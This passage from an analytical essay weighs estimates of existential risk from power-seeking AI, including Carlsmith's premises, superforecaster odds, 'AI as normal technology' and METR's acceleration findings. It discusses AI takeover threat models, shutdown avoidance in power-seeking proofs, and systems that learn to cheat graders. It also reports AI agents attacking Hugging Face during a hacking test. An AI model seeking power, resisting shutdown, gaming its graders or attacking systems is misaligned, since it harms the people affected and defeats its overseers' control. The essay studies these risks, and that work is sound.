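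These odds are several years old, and at least one reviewer, Aschenbrenner, seems to have changed his mind. He gave APS systems a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists a 2024 work of his among forecasts that transformative AI will arrive in 2027. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, which is a higher bar than Carlsmith's. If Aschenbrenner raised his 25% to 100% and kept his other odds the same, his total would rise from 0.5% to about 2%, though he may well have changed those other odds too.

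### Two different ways to reach 2%

A survey that asked only for p(doom) would record Wallace and Anonymous 1 as agreeing, since both put the risk at about 2%. But Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and thought trillion-dollar failures almost certain if the first three premises held. Anonymous 1 expected the systems to arrive but thought that early warnings would let people prevent failures on that scale. Multiplying their odds in the order of the table gives:

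Wallace: 10% × 80% × 30% × 95% × 75% ≈ 1.7%

Anonymous 1: 90% × 50% × 80% × 10% × 90% × 70% ≈ 2.3%

Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, so his product stops at disempowerment.

Now suppose both of them become certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and keep their other odds. Neither reviewer did this calculation, but it needs only the numbers they gave:

Wallace: 100% × 80% × 30% × 95% × 75% ≈ 17%

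Anonymous 1: 100% × 50% × 80% × 10% × 90% × 70% ≈ 2.5%

Certainty about timelines would raise Wallace's risk estimate tenfold but hardly change Anonymous 1's. Carlsmith's would rise from about 5% to about 8%, so Wallace's estimate, which had been lower than Carlsmith's, would be about twice as high. Timelines are a crux for Wallace, meaning a question whose answer would change his view of the larger dispute. High-impact failures are the crux for Anonymous 1. If both reviewers became certain of those instead, Anonymous 1's estimate would rise to about 23%, while Wallace's would stay below 2%.

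Holding the other odds fixed is a simplification. If APS systems arrived early, safety researchers would have had less time to prepare, which might make alignment harder. But they would also have real systems to study, and might find them easier to control than expected. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without learning a lot about what drives their behavior. If developers built them without that understanding, his 30% for alignment difficulty would probably be too low.

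### Where the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have some of them review Carlsmith's report and answer related questions about AI. Twenty-one superforecasters first gave their estimates individually. They then questioned each other as a team, joined by other superforecasters, and made final updates to their estimates in May 2023.

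The second and third columns below give Carlsmith's odds and the superforecasters' median odds. The other columns are calculations from those odds, not anyone's forecasts. A running total is the chance that a premise and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters' running total | Difference in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
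| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% | +0.30 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% | +0.17 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% | +0.54 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% | −1.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% | −3.00 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% | −1.25 |
| Net difference | | | | | −4.62 |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their combined probability for those three is 42%, twice his. With the fourth premise included, the figures are 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters' estimates therefore imply about a one in ten chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That is inconsistent with the view that AI is harmless or that dangerous AI is science fiction. The superforecasters disagreed with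 Carlsmith mainly because they expected people to recover from the damage.

The last column uses a log scale, because differences in percentage points are misleading when numbers multiply. The final premise has the widest gap in points, 55, but going from 95% to 40% cuts the total by only a little more than half. The gap on disempowerment is 35 points, and going from 40% to 5% cuts the total to an eighth. That is three halvings:

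log₂(5% / 40%) = log₂(1/8) = −3

Halvings can be added across premises. The superforecasters' product is 4.62 halvings below Carlsmith's, or about 25 times smaller. The disempowerment premise accounts for 3 of those halvings, about two thirds of the net gap. The premises about failures and catastrophe together add another 2.63, and the first three premises narrow the gap by 1.01.

The final premise is mostly a value judgment, so a good record of predicting events is little help with it. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not deferring to the superforecasters. With his 95% for that premise, their product would have been about 0.5%, still only a tenth of his. He moved only somewhat toward their estimates, because their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him and he was unsure how well their record on short-range questions carried over to questions about 2070. In *Results from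 an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a skeptical group made up mainly of superforecasters also gave a low number, putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of worried experts put it at 20%.

Forecasts also depend on definitions. The superforecasters who gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same year. Both answers can be right because the two terms set different thresholds, but a critic could cite the 40% as the superforecasters' view of AI timelines, while a worried researcher could cite the 80%.

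When Good Judgment asked superforecasters for the overall risk, their answer was 1%, but multiplying their medians for each premise gives 0.2%. The gap may arise partly because the median of people's totals can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. The gap could also mean that the superforecasters distrusted the result of multiplying their own odds.

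### Does multiplying the premises give too low an answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. He blames part of the error on Carlsmith's six-step format, a problem that his MIRI colleague Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy.

The original example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each of the last two even if he had passed the first four. Silver may have been right that the nomination looked unlikely in advance. But passing four stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver believed, so the last two should have looked easier.

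Carlsmith himself had warned that extra premises tend to lower the total. Soares shows how strong the effect is when someone gives every step about 50%:

Three steps: (1/2)³ = 12.5%

Six steps: (1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two results, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the argument's multi-step format. When he tested this on himself, he got 77% with a three-step version and 69% with all six steps, and he thought even 77% was too low.

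Carlsmith had also tried the three-step version. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophe given both, which multiply to just under 5%, about the same as his six-step total. If he had been giving every step a middling probability, the shorter version should have produced a much higher total. This is only weak evidence in his favor, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

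His main reply to Soares was that some predictions really do have many parts. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply several small probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are separate. If one hidden factor drives several steps, it should be its own premise. In Silver's case, that factor might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

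Soares proposed a link of this kind between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. He thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so a world with the first kind of failure would probably face the second. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and was considering revising his fifth premise. Anonymous 1's odds also fit this view, with failures unlikely but disempowerment 90% likely if they happen. The superforecasters' 5% makes sense only if AI can do enormous damage and still be well short of taking over. But Carlsmith saw no similar link between how hard alignment is and when APS systems arrive, so he thought it reasonable to be uncertain about those separately.

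The other part of the objection is that there may be more than one way to reach a catastrophe. For example, Carlsmith's premises might not cover a gradual loss of control, because it need not involve any trillion-dollar failure. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition could cause such a loss, since companies that hand decisions to AI would be cheaper and faster than those that don't. Carlsmith doubted that the routes his premises leave out made up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

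Soares also complains that Carlsmith lets humanity survive if any one of the six premises is false. He offers the reverse argument, in which people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

Chance of survival: 50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5%

These odds also look moderate, and they imply a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares was illustrating the format, not giving his own numbers. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions. For example, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. That is a good objection to this list, but it applies equally to Carlsmith's, since catastrophe might not require all six of his premises. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*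 reports a discussion in which participants thought Carlsmith's model was biased toward optimism, but did not think the right correction was to switch to a model biased toward pessimism.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at about 30% in his review, made a related point by comparing the problem to a board game, where a good player looks for positions likely to lead to a win and doesn't only try to avoid losing on the next turn. He wanted Carlsmith to ask how the world could reach a stable state in which nobody would release a dangerous system. Asking whether a particular system will take over makes it easy to forget that there are many developers and that one careless developer might be enough for a takeover. Carlsmith thought Lifland's question was too broad, because a good long-term future also depends on avoiding human misuse and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that it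 was still worth knowing which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

People who stated a total separately tended to give one higher than the product of their own figures. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his stated total is 65%. For the superforecasters, the product was 0.2% and the stated total was 1%. This fits Soares's claim that the format pushes answers down, although a direct guess can also be wrong. But the format can't explain why the reviewers disagree so much. Kokotajlo and Thorstad judged the same six premises, and their totals are millions of times apart. Even the superforecasters' higher figure of 1% is a fifth of Carlsmith's.

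### Newer estimates with different premises

Later writers have divided the argument differently, so their numbers can't simply replace the older ones in the tables. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four ways humanity might survive. A scientific barrier or a ban on research might keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. If the systems do become that powerful, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

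Humanity is lost only if all four survival stories fail, so this framework is open to Soares's complaint as well. A reader who gave each story a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would put the risk at (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the framework covers the next few thousand years, a much longer period than Carlsmith's, and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction. He criticizes only the paper's case against the alignment story, arguing that it shows AI systems might come into conflict with people, but not that the conflict would destroy humanity.

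The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave a full set of odds in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He thinks there is a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents. He gives a 70% chance that roughly current training methods would be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment, and, if they aren't, a 70% chance that better methods would work. If those also fail, he thinks it 60% likely that a frightening near miss would lead people to shut the technology down. He gives the AI systems that remain an 80% chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone. The chance that everything goes wrong is:

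90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%

Most of his optimism comes from the two steps about alignment. Without them, the product would be about 29%. He is more worried about other ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, such as human misuse, which he puts at about 8%. He still takes the 2.6% seriously, comparing it to the risk of riding in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel, and urges readers to consider working on alignment.

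Max Harms, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, objects to his taking an outside view of each step, meaning that he falls back on general uncertainty instead of imagining the specific world in which the earlier steps have already gone wrong. Harms shows that the same habit can also exaggerate the danger. If someone splits the next century into single years and gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, the chance of dying at some point is:

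1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge and replied that he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. That is the right method, but his second 70% is still hard to defend. If current training methods had failed to align a superintelligence, that would be evidence that alignment is harder than he expects, and he should probably be less confident in the next set of methods. Lowering that 70% to 40% would double his total to about 5%. He could keep the 70% if he had reason to think the new methods would not share the old ones' weaknesses.

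## Why do some critics doubt that superintelligence is near?

Some critics doubt that AI will soon transform the world because they think today's methods cannot produce superintelligence. Others think AI may keep improving quickly but that its effects will arrive slowly. The first view makes Carlsmith's timelines premise less likely. The second mostly affects his later premises about failures and disempowerment, because slow effects would give people more time to notice and fix problems.

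### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society over decades. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

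The prediction depends on separating four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as organizations and laws adapt. The software examples in the table below follow slides by Narayanan, and the legal ones build on a review at Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

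| Stage | In software | In law | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new LLM | A new LLM | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation | A code editor that uses the LLM | A legal research tool that uses it | Making the product dependable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with the editor | Lawyers trying the tool | Learning and changing habits |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Most firms reorganizing around the tool | Contracts, regulation and institutions |

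An invented example illustrates why the stages matter. Suppose a medical use of AI takes two years to invent, two to turn into a product and six to spread through hospitals:

Today: 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 years

With invention twice as fast: 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 years

Even if the invention were instant, eight years of work would remain. The calculation assumes that better AI wouldn't speed up the later stages at all, which is too strong, since AI could help write the product's software or train the hospital's staff. But it can't easily make a regulator or a hospital board decide faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay is very costly.

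Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which they answered readers who had taken "normal" to mean minor. They expect the social effects of AI to be profound and hard to predict. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They also reject the label "AI skeptics" and say that only people in the Silicon Valley bubble could consider their view skeptical.

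Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this new interest was mistaken, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. On their account, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about how fast AI's effects will come. That is consistent, but it means that most news about AI capabilities can't count against their view. They name one exception in a footnote, where they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

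### Reliability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how useful an AI system is. In his slides, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam may not measure the skills the job needs, and a system that can do a task may not do it correctly every time.

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps, every step must go right, and nobody catches mistakes along the way, the chance of success is:

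At 95% per step: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

At 99% per step: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

The first system would look impressive in a demonstration of any single step but would still fail at most jobs. However, the same arithmetic means a modest improvement in reliability can suddenly make a system useful, so a gap that has lasted for years could close quickly. Systems that check their own work would also do better than these figures.

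Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful by making tools, and that AI is another tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as incoherent. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting has a limit because elections depend partly on chance, which no amount of computation can remove.

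*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, objects that the comparison with AI-assisted people is true almost by definition. A team that includes an AI system can always copy the system's answer, so it never has to do worse than the system alone, even if the people contribute nothing. In chess, people eventually stopped contributing. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and then argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. The blogger says that advantage ended in about 2013.

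Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can now do little better than defer to the machine, and they attribute this to the machine's speed. The blogger responds by citing mathematical proof and protein structure prediction, where human experts were stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. In both fields, people had seemed close to a limit, but it turned out to apply only to humans. These cases are a good reason to distrust claims about where the limits lie, although they leave open whether AI could predict elections much better than people do or whether elections are too random for that. The blogger thinks the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

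The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, so the two sides disagree less about the next decade than their titles suggest. But it denies that slow adoption makes a technology normal, since slow adoption may only show that institutions are slow. A change that takes 50 years could still be unlike any earlier one.

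### Newport and LeCun on language models

Cal Newport's doubts are about the technology itself. He wrote his September 2026 essay the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that it would take many more technical breakthroughs, not just larger LLMs. He dismissed recursive self-improvement as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s and that lets them skip the technical details.

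Newport still thinks the pursuit of superintelligence is dangerous, because people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is the Hugging Face attack. Millions of software developers use LLM-powered agents with few problems, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them with poor containment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not extinction, and wants outside intervention to stop it.

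Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at the University of California, Berkeley, has a similar view. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed him after the same events. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term and blamed the attack on bad engineering. He described Geoffrey Hinton's case for superintelligence as a series of steps: scientists have figured out how the brain works, engineers can reproduce it in silicon, they can then copy it as often as they like, and the copies can combine what they learn. Jordan said none of these steps was credible. He has a point about the brain, which scientists are far from fully understanding. But software is easy to copy, and Hinton's conclusion might hold without a copy of the brain if some other design worked well enough.

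In an April lecture at Brown University (2026), Yann LeCun called the bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants to build world models instead, which predict the results of actions and can use those predictions to plan. They would learn from video, audio and other data as well as text. At Davos that January, according to Fortune (2026), he had argued that AI could pass the bar exam and write code but could not really deal with the physical world, which was why there were no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. At a summit in India the next month, an interviewer asked him whether superintelligence was coming soon. He answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

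He was just as dismissive in Seoul on October 12, 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He expected progress to be gradual and spread across many fields, rather than to come from the sudden appearance of one all-powerful system. He also said current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

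That is a large exception, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. If AI can do original work in those two fields, it may help researchers find the new methods that LeCun thinks are missing. His alternative to LLMs might not be safer, either. A system that predicts the results of its actions and plans accordingly is close to what Carlsmith means by agentic planning. LeCun doubts that LLMs will lead to very capable AI and that such AI will arrive soon, but his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to pursue it by another route. He has a financial interest in LLMs falling short, just as their makers have a financial interest in LLMs succeeding.

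### The evidence from late 2026

The most direct evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

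Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without the help of AI would be:

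1 + 20% × (2 − 1) = 1.2

These numbers are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look too fast. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

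An earlier analysis of coding tasks, *METR Time Horizons*, supports the same conclusion. It measures the length of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. For models released in 2024 and 2025, that length doubled about every 3.5 months (about 10.8-fold growth a year), compared with every 7 months (about 3.3-fold) in the older trend. Coding is one of the things AI companies work on hardest, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

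Mathematics has changed even more visibly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. These results refute the general claim that LLMs only repeat what people have already written. LeCun acknowledges this by making an exception for mathematics and software, but the exception makes his description of everything else less convincing, because a few years ago many people would have said the same about mathematics. Proofs are still an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check them more quickly than anyone can check a business strategy or a diplomatic plan.

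Newport's dismissal of self-improvement also looks partly outdated. He was writing about models that program better versions of themselves without people, whereas METR found people working faster with AI. But this effect has been observed inside a company and is no longer just an idea from the 1960s. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that self-improvement arrives by 2028, according to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. A founder's forecast is weak evidence, and the METR assessment is a better reason to take the possibility seriously.

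The same findings are awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the outside limits on building and using powerful AI. METR's estimate doesn't refute this argument, since it covers only one company and about a year of progress, and research can speed up for a while before it is limited by computing power or the time experiments take. However, they named self-improvement as the development that would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so by their own standard they should be somewhat less confident now.

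None of this shows that superintelligence is close. The doubled rate measures progress on tests, and nobody knows how high the scores must go before a system is far better than people at nearly everything. Faster progress also doesn't mean that existing models are about to cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

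### Has AI spread slowly through the economy?

The claim about slow diffusion has held up better. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In their guide they added that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users used one on any given day.

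The wider economy had not changed dramatically by May 2026 either. Thompson pointed out that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet perform any job from 2022 from start to finish, even translation or customer support.

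These figures fit slow diffusion, but they would look much the same early in a fast transformation. AI companies' revenue is a more current measure, since people rarely keep paying for a tool they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth started from a small base, and it is weak evidence of what customers achieve with the tools. Still, several more years of such growth would be hard to reconcile with diffusion that takes decades.

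Slow diffusion would also protect against some dangers less than others. It should limit how quickly AI replaces workers and how soon hospitals and power grids depend on it. But an AI company can use its own new model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers to adopt it, and METR observed the acceleration inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so slow adoption in the wider economy would not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the attack fits that claim only if "deployment" includes experiments inside the company.

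### How well did forecasters predict AI progress?

Skeptical predictions about the pace of AI can be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about risks to humanity and about shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of these results are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

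| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The same people expected too much from green energy, so their error wasn't general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Four AI results are a small sample, and all are the kind of test scores that Narayanan and Kapoor say reveal little about usefulness. Still, they show that well-informed people were too skeptical about what AI would soon be able to do.

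Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' low estimates of existential risk are therefore not necessarily wrong too.

Their mistake about the pace of AI also affects only part of the argument. If the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report raised their probability for timelines from 80% to 100% and kept their other estimates, the product of their estimates would rise only from about 0.21% to about 0.26%. Their main disagreement with him was over disempowerment, and the tournament's test scores give no evidence about that.

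## Why do some critics expect powerful AI to stay under control?

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought that AI would probably become very capable, but they expected people to recover from whatever damage it did. Other critics have different reasons for expecting powerful AI to stay under control. Some think ordinary training will give AI systems acceptable goals. Others doubt that a system with somewhat wrong goals would try to take over, or that people would let it. Until recently both sides argued mostly from theory and analogy, but in 2026 AI agents from two leading companies misbehaved on the open internet, which gave both sides real cases to examine.

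### Does training give AI systems the wrong goals?

MIRI's case for expecting bad goals relies partly on comparing AI training to evolution, as in its sucralose example. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, criticized this comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast interview. Pope thinks training resembles one person's learning more than the evolution of a species, because training adjusts the system itself. He pointed out that evolution never adjusted anyone's desires directly. It shaped genes, the genes built brains that learn from rewards such as sweetness, and each person then learned what to want. People want ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. In the AI equivalent, developers would reward a system for eating ice cream and unsurprisingly get a system that wants ice cream.

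Pope had a similar answer to Yudkowsky's claim that very few of the enormous number of possible minds would care about people. He argued that developers train their systems on human writing and human feedback, which makes some kinds of mind much more likely than they would be if developers picked one at random. Later in 2023, he and Nora Belrose argued that it will be easy to instill human values in an AI, even one that thinks too fast for people to supervise directly.

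Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a more cautious case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepts that an AI system's values would probably differ from people's, but doubts that every difference would be disastrous. She notes that people's values also differ from each other's. As an example of how well a machine can learn something complicated, she points to image generators, which learned to produce convincing human faces without being given a complete list of what makes a face look right.

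The trouble with the comparison is that developers can't see a system's goals the way anyone can see a missing nose. They see its answers and reward the ones they like, so training favors systems that win approval. A system might win approval because it cares about helping or because it has learned what graders reward, and the two would look alike until the graders could no longer check the work. Pope's own account of learning makes this a real possibility, because if systems come to want what training rewards, they may also learn to cheat whenever cheating is rewarded.

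Pope seriously weakens the evolution argument. The argument shows that an optimizing process can produce desires nobody would have predicted from its target, but not that AI training usually will. Pope's criticism removes one reason to be nearly certain that alignment will fail, and leaves room for a wide range of estimates of how hard alignment is.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, has criticized people who imagine that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters who quote this line in a discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* reply that he has missed instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that a system could seek power as a means to something else, without enjoying it. The reply is fair, but it makes the case for power-seeking depend heavily on that hypothesis.

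David Thorstad, who gave the lowest odds of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks the hypothesis treats several distinct claims as one. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) begins with "goal realization", the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe requires "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that they would pursue them so hard that success would permanently disempower humanity.

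Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control of the world, which most people would not want even if they could have it.

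Researchers have tried to support the hypothesis with mathematical proofs, and Thorstad examines two of the best known. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that maximize a reward. The idea behind their result is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If every outcome has a different reward and chance decides which reward goes where:

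Chance that the best outcome requires staying on = 3/4 = 75%

If an agent that stays on had 99 outcomes available, the chance that staying on is the better choice would be 99%. Under most possible rewards, the agent therefore does better by staying on and keeping its options open.

Thorstad's main objection is that developers don't choose rewards at random. The proof shows that choosing a reward takes some judgment, but people want to know what will happen when developers use their judgment. Choosing well may be difficult, as MIRI believes, but that needs a separate argument. The proof's conclusion is also about avoiding shutdown and preserving options, which is much less than taking over the world.

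The other proof comes from a 2015 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. It divides the universe into regions and imagines a superintelligent agent that moves resources between them to make the total value, by its own standards, as high as possible:

Total value = value of region 1 + value of region 2 + … + value of region *n*

An agent that maximizes value will not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Suppose that stripping the region where people live would add 10 units of value somewhere else. An agent that puts no value on that region will strip it, but one that would lose 15 units by harming the people there will leave it alone. The proof is correct for both agents, so the danger depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't care about people. Whether a real system would care is again the question of alignment.

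Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack moral understanding, or to ignore it, needs to give an argument. Some of the threats in the models also have easy technical fixes.

This shows that the proofs don't establish the conclusion people want from them, but not that AI systems will be safe. Carlsmith, in any case, had treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim. Thorstad's comparison with people may also be too comforting. Most people don't rob banks, but some do, and locks and police deter many others. If a company runs thousands of copies of one system, a flaw in the system's values could affect every copy at once.

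Grace doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals single-mindedly enough for the argument to work. Businesses want systems that finish long tasks, but a system can be persistent without giving up everything else for one objective. She also thinks world domination is not a sensible plan for achieving most goals. For example, she would like a good romance, but doubts that taking over the universe is the best way to find one. A worried researcher could answer that taking over is a bad plan for Grace because she would almost certainly fail, and that it might look better to a much more capable system. That answer assumes the system would have an enormous advantage over people, which the critics also dispute.

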